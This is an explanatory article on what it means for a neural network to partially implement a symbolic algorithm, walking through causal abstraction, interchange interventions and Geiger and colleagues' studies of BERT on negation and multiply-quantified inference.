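# What it means to say that a neural network partially implements a symbolic algorithm

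## What would it mean for a neural network to implement a symbolic algorithm?

A neural network is a long chain of numerical operations whose settings, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. A symbolic algorithm is a short list of explicit steps over quantities that a person can name, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". A network implements the algorithm if some part of the network holds each intermediate quantity and the rest of the network uses that part as the algorithm uses the quantity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, look for such matches because a person can read and check five lines of algorithm but not millions of weights.

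Two early studies made a weaker claim of this kind about how BERT, a language model, handles logical inference between sentences. In 2020 Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts concluded that such models "partially embed" theories of word meaning and negation. In 2021 Geiger, Lu and colleagues concluded in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a BERT-based model "partially realizes" the structure of a larger logical algorithm. It helps to know what full implementation would require before asking how partial implementation falls short of it.

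### Right answers and how a network reaches them

Correct answers alone cannot show that a network implements a particular algorithm, because different algorithms can give the same answers. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to evaluate the formula "(1 and 2) or 3", where each number stands for a true-or-false fact. A system could compute this formula directly, or it could compute "(1 or 3) and (2 or 3)", which gives the same answer in all eight cases but has different intermediate results. The model's 99.7% accuracy on test examples supports both formulas equally.

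Arithmetic has the same problem. A network that adds three numbers x, y and z may add x and y first, or y and z, or x and z, or all three at once. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) points out that there are in principle infinitely many possible algorithms, since you can pad any algorithm with useless steps.

To tell whether a network implements a symbolic algorithm, researchers have to look inside it. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some quantity from the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce while processing an input). If a probe recovers x + y from a unit, the unit carries information about x + y, but the network may not use that information.

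In 2021, Geiger and colleagues constructed a tiny network to show that a probe can recover a value that the network's output doesn't depend on. Three digits x, y and z feed three hidden units. The first unit computes x + y, the second computes x + y + z, and the third copies z. The output layer multiplies the three values by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units take the values 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Only the second unit affects the output, so if the first is set to 1,000, the output is still 6. Yet a probe recovers x + y from the first unit without error, since it only has to copy the number, and another probe recovers z from the third. Someone who saw only the probe results might well conclude, wrongly, that the network adds x and y, stores z, and then combines the two.

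Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that for a part of a system to represent something, it must carry the information, and the system must also use that information to perform its task. They connect this to an older dispute in the philosophy of mind. On an early proposal, a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy, because with enough freedom in choosing the map, almost any system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers responded with a stricter condition, that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues follow Chalmers and use the mathematics of causal models to define this mirroring.

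### Swapping a value between two runs

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. It is causal because one can intervene on it by holding a variable at a chosen value, ignoring its rule, and recomputing the variables that depend on it. Algorithms and neural networks are both causal models, but an algorithm has a handful of variables and a network has an enormous number. In a network, each activation is a variable, and the weights supply the rules. Experimenters can intervene on a network more precisely than anyone can on a brain or an economy, because every activation is a number in a computer's memory.

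Geiger and colleagues introduced their method with an algorithm that adds three digits, x, y and z. The algorithm computes S1 = x + y, copies z into a variable w, and outputs S1 + w. The hypothesis is that the network does the same, with S1 at location L1 and w at location L2. A location is usually the whole vector of numbers that the network produces at one layer for one piece of the input. The pairing of variables with locations is called an alignment. The algorithm's inputs and outputs correspond to the network's, so the open question is where, if anywhere, the network represents the intermediate variables.

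To test the alignment, we set S1 in the algorithm and L1 in the network to the same value. We don't know in advance which vector in the network represents a value such as 9, so an interchange intervention copies the vector from another run. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). When the algorithm runs on the source, S1 is 9. If we set S1 to that 9 while the algorithm runs on the base, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the network, we record the vector at L1 during a run on (4, 5, 6), then run the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrite L1 with the recorded vector, and let the later layers finish. If L1 plays the role of S1, the network outputs 12 instead of 6.

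This is an illustration, not an experiment on a trained network. Geiger and colleagues describe what one would do "if this were an actual experiment". In an appendix, they choose the weights of a small network by hand and prove that it matches the algorithm.

A single swap can establish little, even in this worked example. The answer would also be 12 if L1 held y + z (1 + 5 + 6) or x + z (4 + 2 + 6), because every digit of the source is three more than the matching digit of the base. The Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of the same example keeps the source but uses (1, 3, 5) as the base, which gives a different answer for each possibility.

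| What the location holds | Output after the swap, base (1, 2, 3) | Output after the swap, base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 9 |

The constructed network belongs in the bottom row. Swapping the value of its x + y unit does not change the output, however well a probe performs on that unit.

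A swap deliberately puts the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, with L1 set as if the first two digits were 4 and 5 and everything else as if they were 1 and 2. In ordinary runs, L1 and the rest of the network always reflect the same input, so we cannot tell which of them is responsible for the output.

### The exact criterion

The hypothesis about S1 is true only if the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap for every choice of base and source. Three digits make 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs, and a single mismatch makes the hypothesis false. The outputs must also match for every other variable. For w and L2, the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) should give 1 + 2 + 6 = 9.

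An algorithm that passes in full is a constructive abstraction of the network. The term comes from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019), which illustrates the idea with an election. In a detailed model, two advertisements influence 99 individual voters, and the votes add up to a total. A coarser model has three blocs of 33 voters and a winner. It omits how each person voted but still matches the detailed model on what happens if the campaign runs an advertisement. An intervention on a single voter has no counterpart in the coarse model, so the comparison leaves such interventions out.

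The general definition works the same way. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own set of low-level variables, with no overlaps between sets, and a rule that translates the values in the set into a value of the variable. Low-level variables that belong to no set drop out of the picture. Then, in a slightly simplified version of the notation in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, the algorithm H is a constructive abstraction of the network L if

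$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every intervention } i \text{ on the aligned locations.}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the state of the network after intervention i, and τ translates that state into values of the algorithm's variables. ω translates the intervention itself, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the algorithm after the translated intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

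"Every intervention" includes interventions on several locations at once, so the number of tests grows quickly. In one task from Geiger and colleagues, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. This gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for a single intermediate variable, and 81³ = 531,441 when two variables take their values from two different sources. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of a small network by hand to implement the natural algorithm (compare each pair, then compare the two results), and the network passes every test.

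A full pass is strong evidence about the inside of a network. In the addition example, it would mean that L1 holds x + y in a form that the later layers use. It would also mean that L1 passes nothing about z on to the output. This can be true even in a densely connected network where z influences the numbers at L1 and a probe could recover z there.

When some of the swaps fail, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, defined it over all pairs of inputs, but in practice there are so many pairs that researchers often score a random sample. An IIA of 1 over all pairs means the exact criterion holds for the variable. If base and source are always the same input, the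 swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. The setup has changed little since. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of the language model Llama, defines both the exact criterion and IIA relative to a chosen dataset of input pairs, and *Parasite Features* (November 2026) still starts from a network, a hypothetical algorithm, a base and a source.

The smallest example in the 2022 paper shows what IIA can detect that ordinary accuracy cannot. The task is logical AND. The algorithm copies its two inputs into variables V1 and V2 and outputs true if both are true. The network has two hidden units and outputs true if their sum exceeds 1. Unit 1 receives 0.45 if the first input is true and 0.05 if the second is. Unit 2 receives 0.05 and 0.5 for the same inputs. The network is right on all four input combinations because two true inputs give a sum of 1.05 and no other combination gives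 more than 0.55.

With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping V1 gives the algorithm two trues, so it outputs true. In the network, unit 1 takes the value 0.45 from the source and unit 2 keeps its 0.5 from the base. These sum to 0.95, and the network outputs false. Six of the 32 swaps fail, for an IIA of 81.25%. The network matches the algorithm on only two of the eight swaps after which the algorithm outputs true, so the IIA makes the match look better than it is. Geiger and colleagues then applied a single further training step, using the algorithm's output after a swap as the correct answer. The weights moved slightly, and IIA rose to 100%. The network gives the same answers to all four ordinary inputs before and after that step, but it implements the algorithm under this alignment only afterward.

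### Natural language inference and BERT

The BERT studies applied swaps of this kind to natural language inference, a task in which a system decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". For example, "every sleepy cat meows" entails "some sleepy cat meows", on the usual assumption that at least one sleepy cat exists. If the hypothesis is changed to "some hungry cat meows", the pair becomes neutral. A less obvious example is that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

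The task suits the question because logicians have written algorithms for it. In natural logic, the approach behind the 2021 study, an algorithm computes the relation between matching words in the two sentences, then between the phrases containing those words, and so on up to the whole sentences. Each intermediate relation is a variable that one can look for in a network.

BERT is a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, small by 2026 standards. It was first trained to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Researchers then fine-tune it for a particular task by training it further on labelled examples. The base version has 12 layers, and each layer computes one vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word) from all the vectors in the layer below. A run of BERT can be pictured as a grid, with the tokens along the bottom and the layers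 stacked above them. For a classification task, the answer comes from the top-layer vector for a special marker at the start of the input. A location is a cell of this grid, and an interchange intervention copies one cell from the source run into the base run.

### How trained networks measure up

Networks with hand-picked weights can meet the exact criterion, but trained networks of any size almost never do. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not expect a perfect correspondence on real problems, because training is approximate and even their best model made mistakes on the task. In 2022, Geiger and colleagues reported that perfect IIA is rare in complex networks.

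Even a network that makes no mistakes on a task may match an algorithm only in part. Pîslar and colleagues in effect tested the addition example by fine-tuning GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly. They then searched each of its 12 layers for x, y, z and the various partial sums, using a procedure that finds the best-fitting 256-dimensional part of the layer's activations. Up to layer 4 they could find x, y and z separately, so the adding had not yet begun. At layer 11 only the complete sum was left. In the layers between, x + y matched more swaps than y + z or x + z did. They attribute this to the order in which GPT-2 processes text: when it gets to y, it has access to x but not yet to z. But neither x + y nor any other partial sum matched all the swaps in those layers, so the most natural algorithm for the task describes the network's middle layers only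 in part.

Geiger and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, a network that matches an algorithm on all but one input implements a slightly different algorithm, which has an exception written in for that input. They allow that the simpler algorithm might still be the better explanation, and the theory includes approximate abstraction, which tolerates a measured amount of disagreement. But Li and colleagues call intermediate scores "especially hard to interpret". An IIA of 80%, for example, could come from a location that holds the variable on most inputs, or from one that holds some other quantity that usually leads to the same output. The scores for BERT were also intermediate.

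## What did the 2020 study of BERT and negation find?

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) asked whether a network can learn how negation interacts with the meanings of ordinary nouns, and whether a network that gives the right answers reaches them by the steps a logician would use. To keep the second question manageable, they built a dataset that an algorithm with a single intermediate variable can solve.

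### MoNLI and INFER

The dataset, Monotonicity NLI or MoNLI, contains 2,678 sentence pairs. The premise and the hypothesis differ in one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "a man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. If the sentences are swapped, the label is neutral, because the car may not be a taxi. MoNLI has no contradictions, so every pair is labeled either entailment or neutral.

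In 1,202 of the examples, the changed word falls under a "not", which reverses the inference. "The people are not playing instruments" entails "the people are not playing sitars", but not the other way around, because people who aren't playing sitars may be playing violins. The "monotonicity" in the dataset's name refers to whether a sentence stays true when a more general word replaces a more specific one.

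The algorithm, INFER, looks up the relation between the two changed words and stores it in a variable called lexrel. The value is "forward" if the hypothesis has the more general word and "reverse" if it has the more specific one. INFER then checks for "not" and switches lexrel to the opposite value if the word is present. Finally, it returns entailment if lexrel is forward and neutral if lexrel is reverse.

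| | lexrel forward | lexrel reverse |
|---|---|---|
| No "not" | entailment (pug, dog) | neutral (dog, pug) |
| "Not" | neutral (sitars, instruments) | entailment (tree, elm) |

INFER gets every example right because it restates how the dataset was constructed. A network could also get them right by memorizing which pairs of words go with which answer in each kind of sentence.

### BERT's answers before and after fine-tuning

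The study first tested a version of BERT trained on SNLI, a large general-purpose inference dataset. It scored 94.4% on the MoNLI examples without negation and 2.2% on those with it, or about 26 out of 1,202. Guessing between the two labels would have given about 50%. The model scored far lower because it almost always gave the answer that would have been right without the "not". It seems to have used the relation between the words correctly but ignored the negation.

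The authors then fine-tuned the model on negated examples, using different vocabulary for training and testing so that it could not pass the test by remembering words. The 1,002 training examples involved words such as "instrument", "food" and "machine", and the 200 test examples involved "dog", "building", "ball", "car", "mammal" and "animal". BERT scored 90.0% on the test examples, with no significant drop on SNLI. That score is probably a little high, since the authors fine-tuned several versions and reported the one with the best average on the two test sets.

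Models that had no pretraining failed the same test, which suggests that BERT already had the relevant word knowledge before it saw any inference examples. (BERT without pretraining still came out slightly above chance, and the authors took this as a sign of some statistical quirks in the dataset.)

Geiger and colleagues took the 90.0% as evidence that the model computes the relation between the two words. But they called the evidence weak, because there is no formal link between passing such a test and having any particular internal structure.

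### Probing 36 locations

The search for lexrel inside BERT covered only three tokens: the changed word in the premise, the changed word in the hypothesis, and the special marker at the start of the input. With 12 layers above each token, this gave 36 candidate locations.

The researchers first trained small linear probes at all 36 locations, some to recover lexrel and others to recover INFER's final answer. Because a probe can sometimes learn arbitrary labels, they also trained probes on random labels and measured the difference in accuracy. By this standard, the probes could recover lexrel at 34 locations, all except the first two layers above the marker, and the final answer at 32.

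So the probes ruled out very little, but at layers 3 and 4 above the marker they recovered lexrel well and the final answer poorly. This would be expected if the network stored lexrel there as a step toward its answer. The paper presented this as one possible explanation, but the swaps pointed to a different location.

### Seven million swaps at one location

Suppose the base is the pair "this is not a tree" and "this is not an elm", and the source is the pair "a pug runs" and "a dog runs". In each pair, the first sentence entails the second. Lexrel is forward in the source and reverse in the base, where the "not" changes reverse to entailment. If we set lexrel to forward while running INFER on the base, the "not" changes it to neutral. So if a location in BERT holds lexrel, replacing its value for the base with its value for the source should change BERT's answer from entailment to neutral.

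This pair is a good test because a location that held the final answer would behave differently. The source's answer is entailment, so copying it over would leave the output unchanged. Other pairs are less informative.

| Base (answer) | Source (answer) | Output if the location holds lexrel | Output if it holds the final answer | Output if the network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not tree, not elm (entailment) | pug, dog (entailment) | neutral | entailment | entailment |
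| not sitars, not instruments (neutral) | pug, dog (entailment) | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| pug, dog (entailment) | dog, pug (neutral) | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| pug, dog (entailment) | taxi, car (entailment) | entailment | entailment | entailment |

In general, INFER predicts that the output flips when the base and source have different values of lexrel and stays the same when the values match.

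With 2,678 examples, there are about 7.2 million combinations of base and source for each location, or about 258 million for all 36. That was more than the researchers could compute, so they ran a random sample of swaps at each location and chose the location where the successes clustered most, which was layer 3 above the changed word in the hypothesis. They don't report how many swaps they sampled. At the chosen location, they ran all of the roughly 7 million swaps. The results that follow therefore describe the most promising of the 36 locations, and results at a typical location would presumably have been worse.

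### Turning swaps into subsets

Geiger and colleagues did not report the interchange intervention accuracy over the 7 million swaps, a measure that came two years later. They looked instead for sets of examples on which BERT matches INFER without exception. In their terms, BERT implements INFER over a set of examples S if

$$\text{INFER}_{lexrel \leftarrow s}(b) = \text{BERT}_{L \leftarrow s}(b) \quad \text{for all } b, s \in S.$$

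The left side is INFER's output on the base b when lexrel takes its value from the source s. The right side is BERT's output on b when the vector at location L comes from the run on s. This applies the exact criterion to one variable and only to examples in S. Since b and s can be the same example, BERT must also answer every example in S correctly without intervention.

To find such sets, the researchers built a graph with one node for each example. An edge joins two nodes if the swap gives the predicted output in both directions. A clique is a group of nodes in which every two are joined by an edge, so each clique is an interchange-consistent subset. If BERT implemented INFER on all of MoNLI, the graph would be one clique of 2,678 examples.

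Finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-complete, and an exhaustive search is infeasible for thousands of nodes. The study used a greedy method that keeps deleting the node with the fewest edges until only a clique remains. For five examples with edges A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E, the method deletes E first because it has the fewest edges. That leaves D with only one edge, so D goes next, and A, B and C remain as a clique. On a large graph, the method can easily delete a member of a bigger clique early on, so the largest clique could be bigger than the one it finds.

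### Why a subset had to include a changed output

Large cliques can also appear at a location that the network ignores. Swaps there never change the output, and INFER also predicts no change when the examples have the same value of lexrel, so every swap between such examples counts as a success. All the examples with lexrel forward that BERT answers correctly would then form one enormous clique, even though the location has no effect on the output.

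The authors therefore accepted a clique only if it contained at least one causal edge, meaning a pair for which the swap changes the output. To enforce this, the first stage of their search deletes the nodes with the fewest causal edges until every remaining node has at least α of them. (The appendix states the stopping rule in reverse, apparently by mistake.) The second stage is the greedy deletion described above. They tried values of α from 1 to 10 and kept the best results.

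If a clique has even one causal edge, it contains both values of lexrel, and every forward example must then have a causal edge to every reverse example, or the set would not be a clique. The number of causal edges depends on how evenly the examples are split between the two values. A clique of 98 examples has 4,753 edges. If 97 of the examples are forward and one is reverse, 97 edges are causal. With an even split, 2,401 are. The paper reports that each of its subsets had "many" pairs with a causal edge but gives no counts.

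The rule doesn't require a subset to mix sentences with and without "not". If no sentence in the subset contains "not", lexrel and the final answer always match, as in the third row of the table of swaps, and if every sentence contains it, they are always opposite. In both cases, swaps within the subset cannot distinguish a location that holds lexrel from one that holds the answer. The paper describes its largest subset by the words in it and does not report how many of the examples contain "not", so it is hard to tell how much of the evidence bears on negation.

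### The four subsets

The search produced four large subsets with no examples in common.

| Examples in the subset | Share of MoNLI | Swaps between different examples, all as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 3.7% | 9,506 |
| 63 | 2.4% | 3,906 |
| 47 | 1.8% | 2,162 |
| 37 | 1.4% | 1,332 |

The four subsets together cover 245 examples, about 9% of the dataset. The result holds within each subset separately, so a swap between examples from different subsets is not guaranteed to give the predicted output.

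These results can look strong or weak. Within the largest subset, BERT's behavior matched INFER's predictions in all 9,506 swaps, and the authors calculated that a graph with random edges would almost never contain a clique of more than 20. But those swaps are about 0.13% of the swaps at that location, and the authors found the subset by searching for successes.

The examples in the largest subset involve only 13 of MoNLI's 69 distinct hyponyms (the more specific word in each pair, such as "pug" in "pug" and "dog"). The authors concluded that the subset is not a random sample and "reflects a coherent semantic space". On this reading, BERT has a working version of lexrel for one part of the vocabulary. The concentration is evidence that the successes were not scattered accidents, but it less clearly supports lexrel in particular, since a location that held only the hypothesis word might also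 produce subsets that cluster by word.

From the four subsets, Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation". They added "at an algorithmic level of analysis", a phrase from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Their claim was therefore about BERT's procedure as well as its answers. "Partially" refers to the examples covered. The match is exact within each subset, and the subsets contain 245 examples in total. The study did not establish such a match for the other 2,433.

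### The authors' caveats

The authors stressed that they had not shown that BERT fails on larger subsets, and gave four reasons why a better match might exist.

- They ran the full set of swaps at only one location, so another of the 36, or one above some other token, might have done better.
- BERT might keep lexrel in different places for different inputs. Their definition allows for this, but they assumed a single location for all examples to keep the search manageable.
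- A swap replaced a whole vector of 768 numbers. If lexrel takes up only part of it, the swap also carries over whatever else the vector holds about the source, and this could spoil the result.
- The greedy search may have missed larger cliques in the graph they already had.

All four are reasonable, and all suggest that the match may be better than it looked. The authors give less attention to the choices that made the match look better, such as taking the most clustered of 36 locations and the best of several values of α. A reader may also wonder what result would have counted against the claim if a small subset can always be attributed to an imperfect search.

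The third caveat turned out to matter. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the same group tested another fine-tuned BERT on MoNLI, using a learned procedure to pick out part of a vector. At layer 9 above the marker, they found a part that matched lexrel perfectly. But this part split almost perfectly into two smaller ones, one for the identity of each word, and they concluded that it stored the two words side by side rather than the relation between them.

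Geiger and colleagues also wrote that their method was "not yet formally grounded". They defined what it means to implement INFER over a set of examples, but had no general theory of when an algorithm describes a network or how to grade an incomplete match. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a later overview by the same research group, calls the 2020 work "an early version of causal abstraction analysis". It presents the work as an explanation of why such models generalize well on examples with negation, without using the word "partially" in that description. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues kept the interchange intervention, based it on the theory of constructive abstraction, and applied it to an algorithm with many more intermediate variables.

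## What did the 2021 study of BERT and quantified sentences find?

The 2020 study looked inside BERT for an algorithm with one intermediate variable, and in 2021 Geiger and colleagues looked for an algorithm with 14, arranged in a tree. Their BERT model did well on a dataset that other general-purpose networks had done poorly on, and they asked whether it did so by reproducing the tree in its layers.

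### Sentences with two quantifiers

*Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI). Every sentence follows one template: quantifier, adjective, noun, "does not", adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun. The adjectives, the adverb and "does not" are optional. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs come from lists of 100 words each. A typical sentence is "Every silly professor sells not every book."

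Word meanings hardly matter in MQNLI. If the premise and the hypothesis have different nouns in the same slot, the dataset treats the nouns as unrelated, so a network only has to detect whether they are the same. The difficulty comes from how quantifiers and negation interact. To label the pairs, the researchers translated them into formal logic and ran a theorem prover. About 98% of the pairs would have been neutral, so they sampled until the three labels were equally common. Guessing therefore gives about 33% accuracy.

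High accuracy on the original version of the task was weak evidence that a network had learned it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, got 95.6% of the test examples right, but it had mostly learned the quantifiers and the negation and made little use of the specific nouns and verbs. On neutral examples whose label depended on the nouns and verbs, it scored 26.9%.

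*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) then introduced a harder version. Its 500,000 training examples cover every input that each step of the algorithm can receive, and as little else as possible. The paper calls such a training set "fair" because a simple learner can learn from it to solve the test perfectly, if the learner is also given the tree and the correct value at every node. BERT's training included such values too.

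### How the tree reaches an answer

Like any natural logic algorithm, this one starts with pairs of matching words and works up to the whole sentences. It uses seven relations, including equivalence, entailment, reverse entailment (the hypothesis's phrase entails the premise's) and independence.

In one example from the 2019 paper, the premise is "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and the hypothesis is "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". Earlier words take scope over later ones, so "does not kick some large rock" means "kicks no large rock".

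| Phrase in the premise | Phrase in the hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| happily kicks | kicks | entailment |
| rock | large rock | reverse entailment |
| happily kicks every rock | kicks some large rock | entailment |
| happily kicks every rock | does not kick some large rock | alternation |
| tall kid | tall kid | equivalence |
| the whole premise | the whole hypothesis | entailment |

The third row follows from the first two and a rule for the pair "every" and "some". Anyone who happily kicks every rock also kicks some large rock, since the dataset assumes that large rocks exist. Adding "does not" on one side turns entailment into alternation, where the two phrases can't both be true of someone but can both be false. So if the first phrase is true of every tall kid, the second is true of no tall kid, and the answer is entailment.

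After the first step, the algorithm no longer uses the words. It treats the pair "baker" and "happy baker" exactly like the pair "rock" and "large rock", because both stand in reverse entailment. If BERT works like this, some location in it should hold "reverse entailment" in a form that one can copy from a sentence about bakers into a sentence about rocks.

### BERT's score on the hard test

BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right. A BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions, got only 46.3%, even though it had learned 99.4% of its training examples. BERT needed pretraining to do this well, since a version that started from random weights got only about 49.1%.

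In 2019, the only networks to do well on this test had the tree built into their architecture. One averaged 80.2% and another 90.3%. Geiger and colleagues compared BERT with the first and described BERT's performance as state of the art, which is slightly overstated because the second network scored higher. But BERT was the first general-purpose network to come close, and its architecture didn't include the tree. Geiger and colleagues trained several versions of BERT with different settings and random seeds and kept the one that was most accurate on a separate development set, so the results below describe a single trained network.

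### A separate algorithm for each node

The researchers tested simplified versions of the 14-variable algorithm rather than the full algorithm. They wrote one version for each node of the tree, with that node as the only intermediate variable. The version for the object noun phrase uses the object's adjective and noun from each sentence, four words in all, to compute the relation between the two phrases. It then computes the answer directly from that relation and the other 14 words.

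Two sentence pairs, adapted from the paper's illustration, show what a swap should do. The base pair is "some happy baker sings" and "no baker sings", a contradiction. The source pair is "every baker sings" and "some happy baker sings", an entailment. The first noun phrase in the base ("happy baker") entails the second ("baker"), while the source has them in the opposite order, so its relation is reverse entailment. With the source's relation, the base would be equivalent to "some baker sings" and "no happy baker sings", which is neutral. So if a location holds the relation between the noun phrases, copying its vector from the source into the base should change BERT's answer from contradiction to neutral. A location with no effect would leave the answer at contradiction, and one that held the final answer would change it to entailment.

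Any vector in BERT might hold a given variable, so the researchers chose a limited set of candidate locations for each one. For the object noun phrase, they considered the vectors above the four words in question and above the special markers that begin the input and end each sentence. They excluded the last of the 12 layers because only the starting marker affects the answer there. This gave dozens of locations per variable.

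They then took 1,000 examples that BERT answered correctly and, at each location, ran the swap for all one million ordered pairs. The 154 combinations of node and layer took over an hour each on average.

As in 2020, they looked for the largest clique in the graph of successful swaps. They argued that this measure has a theoretical basis that a count of successful pairs lacks, because the exact criterion holds in full within a clique. They also required the clique to contain at least one impactful edge, a pair for which the swap changes the algorithm's output. In their view, this guarantees that the network uses the variable, although one impactful edge is a lenient requirement for a clique with tens of thousands of edges.

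### The cliques

The paper gives these sizes for the best location of each variable, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples.

| Variable | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| Negation | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Object adjective | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Subject quantifier | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Predicate, with any negation | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| Verb | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Verb with adverb | 11.4 | 0.4 |
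| Object noun | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| Adverb | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Object quantifier | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Subject adjective | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Subject noun phrase | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Subject noun | 5.5 | 1.2 |

The table has 13 rows because the paper's own table leaves out the fourteenth variable, the predicate before negation ("happily kicks every rock"). Geiger and colleagues show that variable's clique sizes only in a plot in the appendix.

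The object noun phrase has a much larger clique, at 38.3%, than the other variables. Half of the variables have cliques of 11.4% or less. The paper mainly discusses the object noun phrase, and a reader who knows only the 38.3% figure will overestimate how well the tree as a whole fits.

For the object noun phrase, the best location was layer 4 above the object adjective in the premise. The clique there has 383 examples, so BERT's output matched the algorithm's on all 146,306 swaps between different members. The largest subset in the 2020 study had 98 of 2,678 examples. The 2021 clique contains about ten times as large a share of the examples tested, though the two studies used different datasets and sampled them differently.

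The vector above a single word of the premise can encode a relation between two phrases, even though the hypothesis comes later, because each layer of BERT draws on all the tokens in the layer below. By layer 4, the vector can contain information about both sentences. The word can even be a meaningless placeholder, which fills the slot when a premise has no object adjective, since BERT computes vectors above it as it does for any other token.

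Geiger and colleagues concluded that, on these 383 examples, BERT combines the four words into a representation of the relation between the noun phrases and then combines that representation with the rest of the input to get the answer. They said this analysis is valid only on the subset. The swaps didn't necessarily fail in most cases for the other 617 examples, because a single failed swap with one member of the clique excludes an example. Agreement over the whole sample could therefore be much higher than the clique suggests, or not much higher. The paper plots success rates at each location for swaps that involve a change in the output, but the text doesn't give the numbers.

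Probes would have been little help in finding the location, because probes trained on 12,800 examples could recover the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every location the researchers considered. The swaps worked well at only a few of these locations.

The researchers also tried 22 slightly different algorithms, in which the variable depends on one extra word or on one or two fewer. All had smaller cliques than the object noun phrase, although some came close.

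### Comparison with the BiLSTM

The BiLSTM's largest cliques contain between 4 and 25 examples, so the method does not find large subsets in every network. This check is useful because the researchers choose the best of dozens of locations and then search for the best subset.

The comparison with the BiLSTM is less informative about what sets BERT apart, because the BiLSTM has a different architecture, had no pretraining and fails the task. A network that cannot do the task can hardly be carrying out an algorithm that solves it, so one would expect its cliques to be small. A comparison with a network that scores about as well as BERT but gets its answers in some other way would be more informative.

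### Testing one variable at a time

In the tree, the relation between the object noun phrases helps determine the relation between the predicates, which helps determine the relation between the negated predicates, and so on up to the answer. None of the cut-down algorithms contains this chain, because each has only one intermediate variable and goes from that variable to the answer in a single step.

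A network could work out the relation between the object noun phrases correctly and then look up the answer in an enormous table, with one entry for every combination of that relation and the remaining words. It would pass every test for the object noun phrase, but nothing in it would correspond to the upper part of the tree. Tests on the other variables might reveal this, but 13 separate partial successes are not a test of the whole. The 383 examples that work for the object noun phrase may have little overlap with the 114 that work for the verb, and there may be no sizable set of examples on which all the variables work at once.

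Testing the tree itself would require fixing a location for every variable and swapping several of them at once, from different sources. Another test would be to swap the object noun phrase and check whether the location for the predicate takes on the value the tree predicts. The study reports neither kind of test. Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that they had a separate hypothesis for each variable, unlike in their addition example, where they tested a single algorithm.

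The researchers wrote in the body of the paper that BERT "partially realizes" the causal structure of the natural logic model, and in the abstract that it "successfully realizes parts of" that structure. The abstract's wording is closer to the experiments, which tested parts of the tree. But readers can't tell from either phrase that even the best-supported part holds up on 38.3% of the sampled examples, and most of the others on less than 15%.

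### The intermediate relations were in the training data

To help BERT learn the tree's relations, Geiger and colleagues added 11 shorter examples for every training example, each consisting of a pair of matching phrases and the relation the algorithm computes for them. From the sentences about kicking rocks, for instance, BERT would receive "rock" and "large rock" in their usual positions, with everything else masked, and learn to output "reverse entailment". Without these extra examples, its test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%.

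They had a good reason to include them. The hard version of MQNLI is fair only if the learner is given the values at the nodes, and the 2019 networks were given them too. But because this model had that help, finding the relation between noun phrases inside it with swaps is not evidence that a network trained only to label sentences would learn that relation by itself.

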